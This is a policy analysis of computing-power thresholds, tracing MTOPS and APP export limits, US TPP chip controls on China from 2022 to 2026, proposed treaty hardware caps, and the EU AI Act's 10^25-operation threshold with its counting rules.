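Government experts and industry representatives had told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the US and its partners had agreed on the year before. APP counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, the long format that scientists use for precise simulations. Each processor's rate is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added up:

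APP = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two types compared on typical programs. It set the new threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector computer reached this with 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, while an ordinary computer or cluster needed 2.5 trillion.

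The weights partly solved the problem of adding up unlike machines by counting one vector processor as three ordinary ones of the same speed. This ratio can't be exactly right for every program, but it let officials raise the limit for common machines while still controlling specialised supercomputers. Officials also stopped counting operations on short numbers. AI chips now use these operations for most of their work, and the later US rating for those chips, Total Processing Performance, counts them again.

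MTOPS had no fixed conversion rate to the new unit. For some minor thresholds, officials found a chip whose old rating matched the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. A threshold of 6 MTOPS, for example, became 0.00001 trillion, the rounded APP of an Intel 386. Another chip with the same old rating could have produced a different threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again concluded that the President's report did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 act.

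### Faster than prices fell

Between January 1996 and March 2002, the threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold, or about 72% a year. For military buyers it rose 95-fold, or about 111% a year. The civilian threshold rose only 17% a year until August 1999, then almost tripled every year.

If cheaper computing alone had caused the 72% growth, the price of a given speed would have had to fall by about 42% a year. For comparison, Luduvice and Pinheiro give a 12.5% annual fall in the price of information and communication equipment between 1990 and 2001, which lets the same money buy only 14% more each year. Computers alone probably got cheaper faster than that broad category. As a rough check, the 1998 Pentium II had about 68 times the rating of the 1985 Intel 386, an increase of about 40% a year. If the two chips cost about the same when new, the price per MTOPS fell by about 29%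 a year.

Falling prices therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the increase. Part of the rest came from the decision to take clusters into account, and the 190,000 figure was based on a forecast about servers that hardly anyone was making yet.

### Would a dollar threshold have done better?

Suppose that in January 1996 the government had required a licence for any computer that cost more than a new 7,000-MTOPS machine. If prices fell by 29% a year, the same money would have bought about 23,000 MTOPS in August 1999, 38,000 in January 2001 and 57,000 in March 2002. The dollar threshold would have been looser than the actual one until the end of 2000 and stricter afterwards. Officials could have skipped the increases of 1999 and 2000, but they would still have had to decide how to treat clusters.

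Unlike the MTOPS threshold, a dollar threshold would also have stopped covering computers as they got cheaper, even though the number of operations needed to simulate a nuclear explosion doesn't depend on price. At the same rate of price decline, a 10,000-MTOPS computer would have dropped below the dollar threshold in early 1997, but officials believed that such machines had many strategic uses. The government would not have had to announce the change or report it to Congress. To keep controlling those machines, it would have needed to lower the threshold every year, so a dollar threshold would not necessarily have required fewer revisions.

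Price is somewhat related to controllability, since makers usually sell expensive machines in small numbers and directly to the user. The 1996 rule also required exporters to record the dollar value of every shipment of computers at or above 2,000 MTOPS, so they had the data. But a used supercomputer can be cheap and still fast, and a seller can offer a discount to get below a price limit. Clusters would not have been covered by a price limit on single machines, just as they were not covered by a speed limit. A dollar threshold would also have been awkward to share with the 32 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, because its value in their currencies would have changed with exchange rates.

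Another option was to index the threshold. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had suggested this for supercomputers, calling fixed thresholds obsolete. A threshold of, say, 20 times the rating of a common office computer would have risen with the market without any price data. It would also have passed 10,000 MTOPS automatically, so someone would still have had to check whether it covered the computers that weapons designers needed.

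## US chip controls and national limits on installed compute, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to a physical limit on exports to China, this time for individual AI chips instead of whole computers. Since 2023 the bureau has called its unit Total Processing Performance (TPP). Officials later used TPP to limit how much computing power countries could buy and how much a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

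### Speed multiplied by bit length

A chip's rating is its theoretical peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, and multiplying by the length cancels this out. If the limit were on speed alone, the same chip would have two ratings, and exporters would prefer the lower one.

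When the two effects don't cancel exactly, exporters must use the format that gives the highest rating. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, and its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same result. In the B300, Nvidia mainly sped up 4-bit arithmetic, to about 15,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. The B300 is therefore rated two-thirds higher than the B200 under the law, though it is little faster for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

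Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. TPP doesn't count these higher speeds. If it did, the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, would have a rating of 31,664, above the limit in the 2026 rule on sales to China.

### Performance density

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, with a rating of 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower connections and the same arithmetic speed. Buyers could also have linked many smaller chips, as they had linked small computers in the 1990s.

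The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed both workarounds. It dropped the condition on connections, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has 814 mm² of silicon and a performance density of 19.4. The table gives the 2023 limits for data-centre chips.

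| Treatment for exports to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with denial presumed | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence, with denial presumed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the bureau | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the bureau | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 250 mm² of silicon. Four of these chips together have slightly more computing power than an H100, but each is below 4,800. Their density of 16 now puts them in the strictest category. To get the density below 5.92, the company would have to spread the same performance over at least 676 mm², and four such chips would use more than three times as much silicon as one H100. Silicon is expensive, so the density limit discourages the workaround partly by making it cost more. Even then, the exporter would have to notify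 the bureau.

Gaming chips also perform many operations for their size. Officials therefore exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so whether the controls apply to a chip can depend on how its maker markets it.

### How much of an H100 is an H20?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed but gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100.

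| Property | H100 | H20 | H20 as a multiple of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989.5 trillion | 148 trillion | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. In training, the chip handles thousands of tokens each time it reads the model, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A run that takes 29 days on H100s would take 195 days on the same number of H20s.

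Generating text is different because the model produces one token at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 70 GB of memory. For each new token, the chip reads all 70 GB and performs about 140 billion operations. An H100 can read the model 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 is 19% faster with a single user. The H20's arithmetic units could handle about 2,100 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time.

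Operators usually serve many users together, so each time the chip reads the model from memory, it produces a token for every user. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 becomes faster at about 44. This simple calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20.

TPP gives memory no weight. A regulator who weighted arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth equally would count an H20 as 0.67 of an H100 using a simple average, or 0.42 using a geometric one. The price equation that Luduvice and Pinheiro fitted to launch prices implies 1.07, because it gives memory a large weight and assigns a higher value to chips that draw less power, as the H20 does. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly true of TPP, but the H200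 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth.

TPP is therefore a reasonable unit if a government mainly wants to slow the training of large models, but a poor one for limiting how many copies of a finished model a country can run. American officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth.

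### An allocation for each country

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration released in January 2025, is probably the clearest attempt so far to limit a country's stock of compute by law. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes it as an effort to set the terms of the global AI market. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

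The allocation covered exports from 2025 to the end of 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that officials would normally approve licences until a country's total reached the allocation and then refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security set up an online dashboard for the allocations.

A running total of exports approximates the stock of installed chips, but it leaves out chips that arrived before the rule and doesn't fall when a chip burns out. In economists' terms, it is the perpetual inventory method with an opening stock of zero and no depreciation. Ignoring wear makes little difference over three years, because few new chips wear out that quickly. Over ten years, a country could use up its allocation and have few working chips left.

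The exemptions were large. The fact sheet White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives most of them in numbers of advanced chips:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the allocation. The rule set this limit for each customer and year, so ten customers could have brought in 51,000 extra chips by the end of 2027.
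- A company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the default for a whole country.
- The largest cloud companies, once approved, could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in any one country. For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents, that would be 140,000.

A government that signed an agreement with Washington could also double its country's allocation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls*. The 790 million limit therefore applied to buyers the US had not vetted. A country's total stock could grow far beyond it if companies the US trusted owned most of the chips.

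The rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. A few days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. Chip companies and friendly governments outside the group of 18 had protested. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Nobody enforced the allocations, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

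### What 790 million TPP amounts to

The same allocation covers fewer chips of each new generation. Its monetary value changes over time, as the H100 and B200 rents reported earlier show.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the allocation | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | $743 million at $1.70 an hour (October 2025) |
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | $1.20 billion at $2.74 (October 2026) |
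| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | $952 million at $4.95 (late April 2026) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | $1.74 billion at $9.07 (late November 2026) |
| B300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | – |

If the framework had instead limited each country to chips with a yearly rent of $1 billion, each could have had about 23,100 B200s in late April 2026. That is equivalent to 52,400 H100s, which is close to the real allocation. By late November, the limit would have fallen to 12,600 B200s, or 28,600 H100-equivalents. A country that had bought its full allowance in April would then have been far over the limit without buying any more chips.

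The physical limit has a different weakness. It shrinks as a share of the world's AI computing capacity. By Epoch AI's estimates, 50,000 H100s made up about 0.7% of that capacity at the end of 2024 and 0.25% a year later. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, they would make up about 0.03% by the end of 2027.

But the allocation would not have prevented large training runs, because 49,900 H100s in one cluster can perform 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilisation.

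### The 2026 rule for H200-class chips

China had no allocation under the framework and faced a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

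| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The figures for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. In 2022, a chip escaped control if it was below either of two limits. It now has to be below both to have a real chance of approval, so a manufacturer can't make up for weak arithmetic with very fast memory. With two separate limits, regulators also don't have to decide how much memory bandwidth is worth one unit of arithmetic. Memory capacity has no limit, although exporters must report it.

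The MI325X falls just within the limits, by 1% for TPP and 8% for bandwidth. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. The TPP level above which they presume denial of a licence for China has risen from 4,800 to 21,000 in a little over three years, about 57% a year. The threshold for civilian buyers in the 1990s rose by 72% a year, though computers below that threshold needed no licence.

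The rule also limits China's total purchases. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP that American customers have received since the product's launch. All chips of one model have the same TPP, so counting chips would give the same result, as would counting dollars if everyone paid the same price. The choice of weights or price index therefore doesn't affect the ratio. The limit also rules out chips designed only for export, like the H20, because they have no American sales. Its weakness is that it has no fixed upper bound, so if American customers buy a million more H200s, China may buy another half a million.

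Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm the chips' TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. This check is much stronger than any that governments apply to training runs, for which they rely on the developer's own count. The check works because a chip's rating stays the same wherever the chip goes.

### Licences and deliveries

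Records that a House of Representatives committee released on 19 November 2026 show that US officials licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). Officials approved them within six months (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be 13.9 billion, almost 18 times a country's default allocation under the abandoned framework.

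Far fewer chips seem to have arrived in China. In July, a senior Commerce Department official said the quantity so far was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China required its own import licences, and the first deliveries under them came in August. Even then, most of the chips covered by each buyer's American licence had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

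Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January rule still applies, but for now it limits very little trade.

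### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting one in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. The bureau's rule of November 2026 therefore requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres which share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

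Twelve million TPP is the capacity of 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 B300s. At October 2026 transaction prices, renting the H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month, which a large company can easily afford. At 40% utilisation, the H100s could perform 9.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A Chinese developer can therefore stay below the limit and still train a fairly large model if it is willing to wait. TPP measures capacity, so the figure is the same whether a customer rents the chips for a week or keeps them all year.

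The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network, because the bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat. Whether the limit applies to a set of chips can therefore depend on how the customer uses them, not only on how fast they run.

### Limits in proposed treaties

All these limits come from one government and apply mostly to its rivals. Some researchers want countries to accept a common limit on hardware, usually to support a ban on large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals with hardware thresholds ranging from 16 H100s to about 1,000. The lowest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. Their 2025 draft agreement would require anyone with a larger cluster to register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

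The main argument for such limits is that inspectors can find and count chips, whereas a training run leaves little physical evidence. A hardware limit also gives inspectors time. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a model trained secretly on an unregistered cluster of that size would be out of date before the run finished. A thousand H100s need only 29 days, so a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 operations but registered only clusters of more than 1,000 H100s would leave a large gap. That registration threshold would be much safer with a ban at 10^26 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s almost eight years.

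Small clusters, however, are hard to detect. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, 16 of them draw about 23 kilowatts, as much as a few home chargers for electric cars. At $30,000 each, they cost about $480,000, which most universities and small companies could afford but most individuals could not. A limit of 16 H100s would subject thousands of harmless users to inspection. A limit of 1,000 would cover far fewer users, and a cluster of that size would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which is easier to notice.

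The owner of many small clusters could also train one model across all of them over the internet. Slow connections make this inefficient, but developers are working on methods that need less communication. A treaty would need a rule similar to the American one on linked data centres, and inspectors would have to find the links.

Signatories also have to agree on what counts as an H100-equivalent. Sixteen H100s equal 107 H20s in arithmetic speed but 13 in memory bandwidth. A country that makes chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory would argue for converting by arithmetic speed, and its rivals would argue for memory bandwidth. Diplomats could set separate limits for arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, as the January 2026 rule does, so that neither side had to accept the other's conversion.

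Better algorithms would weaken any fixed hardware limit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then after three years 16 H100s can do what once took 432. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips and would meet strong objections from scientists. The alternative is to lower the hardware limit regularly. The signatories would have to agree to each reduction, which would bring more owners under the rules even though they had bought their chips legally.

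## The EU AI Act: a line at 10^25 operations

The European Union applies its strictest rules for AI models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A run of that size costs about $14 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour each, assuming 40% utilisation. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Unlike the export controls, the threshold doesn't stop anyone from building or selling a model.

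The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### A presumption that developers can contest

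Article 51 of the AI Act defines the strictly regulated models by their abilities rather than their operations. It covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them unless its developer shows otherwise.

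Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the operations before the main training run starts. It should notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. With the notification, the developer can use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model will not be among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't count as an argument, because the Commission considers that even a well-guarded model poses the risk.

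The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A developer whose model is just above 10^25 operations therefore has a better case for rebuttal each year, as the leading models improve. Rebuttals can correct for an outdated threshold in this way, but only one model at a time and at the developer's expense.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

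Finally, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the legislators gave it. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise it.

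### The two smaller thresholds

Under the guidelines, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even at 10^24, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

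The Commission based the 10^23 threshold on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. An earlier draft had a different threshold and included more small models as examples. The Commission then dropped several of these that universities and non-profits had trained for research, so the threshold depends partly on which models it considered typical. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of this size and another 126 possible ones.

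Under the other rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the operations that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, one-third is about 1.3 × 10^25, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission uses a fraction because a larger model takes more operations to train on the same amount of text. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for modifying a model in the strictest category is one-third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, so a developer that keeps its figure secret can make the rule stricter for companies that modify its model.

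Few modifications come close to using one-third of the original model's compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations for Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama 3.1. That is about 1/25,000 of the one-third threshold. But small modifications can matter. In one experiment they describe, extra training that used about 2% of a small model's original compute raised its score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it does poorly at identifying modifications that make a model more dangerous.

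### Counting one run in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The count from the model is

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9.0 × 10^24 operations

which is below the threshold. The developer used 6,000 H100s for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. Each chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the engineers measured utilisation at about 45%. The count from the hardware is

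6,000 × 4.32 million × 989 trillion × 0.45 = 1.15 × 10^25 operations

which is above it.

A gap of this size is normal. Erben and colleagues compared both counts for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The formula for the model leaves out some operations, while the hardware count depends on an average utilisation figure and doesn't distinguish training from other work on the same chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both counts and that regulators use their geometric mean, which is 1.02 × 10^25 here, just over the threshold.

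However, the Commission accepts either count within its 30% margin. In the example, 30% above the lower count is 1.17 × 10^25, which is more than the higher count. The developer could therefore use the lower count in good faith and not notify anyone.

Regulators would find it hard to prove such a developer wrong. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, which makes it harder to check records with the companies that run them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two counts as evidence that a company had broken the rules, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A 30% error matters less than it seems, because the training compute of leading models grows by that much in about two months at the pace of recent years.

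### What belongs in the count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computing used for training, and it isn't obvious what that includes. The easiest part is numerical precision, which the Commission's rule ignores. Erben and colleagues agree with this rule because a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The main risk is a mistake in estimating operations from the hardware. A developer who uses an H100's 16-bit rating for an 8-bit run will report half the true figure.

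Experimental designs are harder cases. BitNet, a method from 2023, stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. For such models, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. The count for the model in the example would then drop from 9.0 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23 operations. But they derived the 0.16 from the energy each step uses, not from the number of steps. This in effect changes the unit from operations to energy, which seems inconsistent with counting all precisions equally.

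Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produced. Suppose the developer in the example had a similar model write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth as 1 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text took 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.0 × 10^24 operations. The Commission counts all of these operations, including those used for the discarded text, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer makes the text publicly accessible, however, the Commission no longer counts the operations used to generate it, because the text may be indistinguishable from other public text. The same model's total then returns to 9.0 × 10^24.

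Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the generation of synthetic data that other developers could reuse, so that the rules treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. But the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so the Commission had little room to adopt that approach.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues count the attempts because these depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's rule on private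 synthetic data seems to include them too, though it leaves out the training of any separate model that scores the attempts.

Failed experiments don't count under either approach. A developer could make eight failed trial runs of 10^24 operations each, use the lessons to train the final model with 9.0 × 10^24, and stay under the threshold after using 1.7 × 10^25 in total. The argument for excluding the trial runs is that they taught the engineers something but did not change the final model's parameters. Excluding them also makes the count much simpler, but a developer's computing bill can be nearly twice the cost of the operations counted.

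In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission doesn't count the large model's training toward the small model's total, so the small model can stay below the threshold even if its abilities took far more than 10^25 operations to create. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal commentary, lists distillation, algorithmic efficiency and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds.

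Combining models has the opposite problem. If a developer combines five existing models of 3 × 10^24 operations each into one larger model, the Commission counts the total, 1.5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because combining models usually adds little ability. They admit that a developer could exploit this by hiding a lot of computing in the smaller models.

### More models above the threshold

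In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will be trained with more than 10^25 operations. They assume that the computing available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run used about 90% of all training compute. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

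| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Early counts fit the forecast fairly well. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025, six of which had come out in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, there would have been about 55 by the end of 2025, above the forecast's median but within its range. Kumar and Manning checked that their method reproduced the numbers for 2020–2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted it to data from the same years.

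The forecast doesn't give the number of models that the Act covers. Some developers, particularly in China, may never offer their models in Europe. But the database behind the forecast includes only models that are notable for their cost, popularity, performance or influence, so it probably misses some. Other forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues' estimates for the year from August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models.

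This growth comes mostly from companies spending more, and only in small part from falling prices. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, so spending must roughly triple each year for the total to grow 4.1-fold. The number of models above the threshold could therefore keep rising even when chip rents rise, as they did in 2026.

### More ability below the threshold

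Better algorithms cause the other drift. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency triples each year, while the nine-month doubling time mentioned earlier implies that it grows about 2.5-fold. Both figures are uncertain because testing old and new algorithms at the scale of the largest models would be extremely expensive. Erben and colleagues add that progress tends to come in sudden jumps.

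EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The table shows what the threshold would be three years later if the Commission had adjusted it to keep one thing constant.

| What stays constant | Change per year | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | divided by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Cost in dollars | multiplied by 1.35 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Distance from the largest runs | multiplied by 4 to 5 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 |

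The highest figure is more than 1,700 times the lowest. A threshold for a fixed level of ability would be less than four times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, so it would cover a large share of those models. A dollar threshold would have risen, but far more slowly than one tied to the largest runs.

Erben and colleagues considered a cost threshold for the EU and found little advantage in it, because regulators would have to adjust it for changing prices as well as for better algorithms.

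The wording of the Act supports a higher threshold, since the Act is aimed at the most advanced models and the Commission doesn't read "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability. But a model that could help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for example by using newer models for defence, and that the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold. Adaptation is plausible for some risks, such as attacks on software that defenders can repair, but less plausible for biological weapons.

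### Computing after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more computation for each one. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. If the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes 1,000 tokens, it performs about 2 × 10^14 operations. If it first reasons for another 99,000 tokens, it performs 100 times as many. A billion such answers take 2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as its training took, and none of those operations count towards the threshold.

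A smaller model with more time to think can therefore match a larger one, and the same model can be more or less able depending on how much its user pays. Erben and colleagues leave this computing out because it usually happens after the developer has released the model, often under someone else's control. That is sensible for a rule about developers, who can't know how long every customer will let the model run. But the Commission's tests should then include long reasoning, or they will understate what a model can do.

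### The dispute over the number

By mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about the risks of AI, also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows rebuttals, so they presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure.

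Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations. They thought that compute thresholds work best for selecting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26, so even the higher threshold would be slightly too low to select only 20.

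The Commission's limited capacity is a good reason to raise the threshold. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover about two models for each member of staff, and a thorough evaluation can take a team weeks.

The best reason not to raise the threshold is algorithmic progress. If efficiency has tripled every year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 is as capable as one trained with 1.35 × 10^27 would have been three years earlier. That is 27 times as many operations as the largest training run of 2023 used. With a threshold of 10^26, the developer would have none of the extra duties unless the Commission designated the model. A small unit might find designation harder than handling notifications, because it would have to find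 the models and justify designating them itself.

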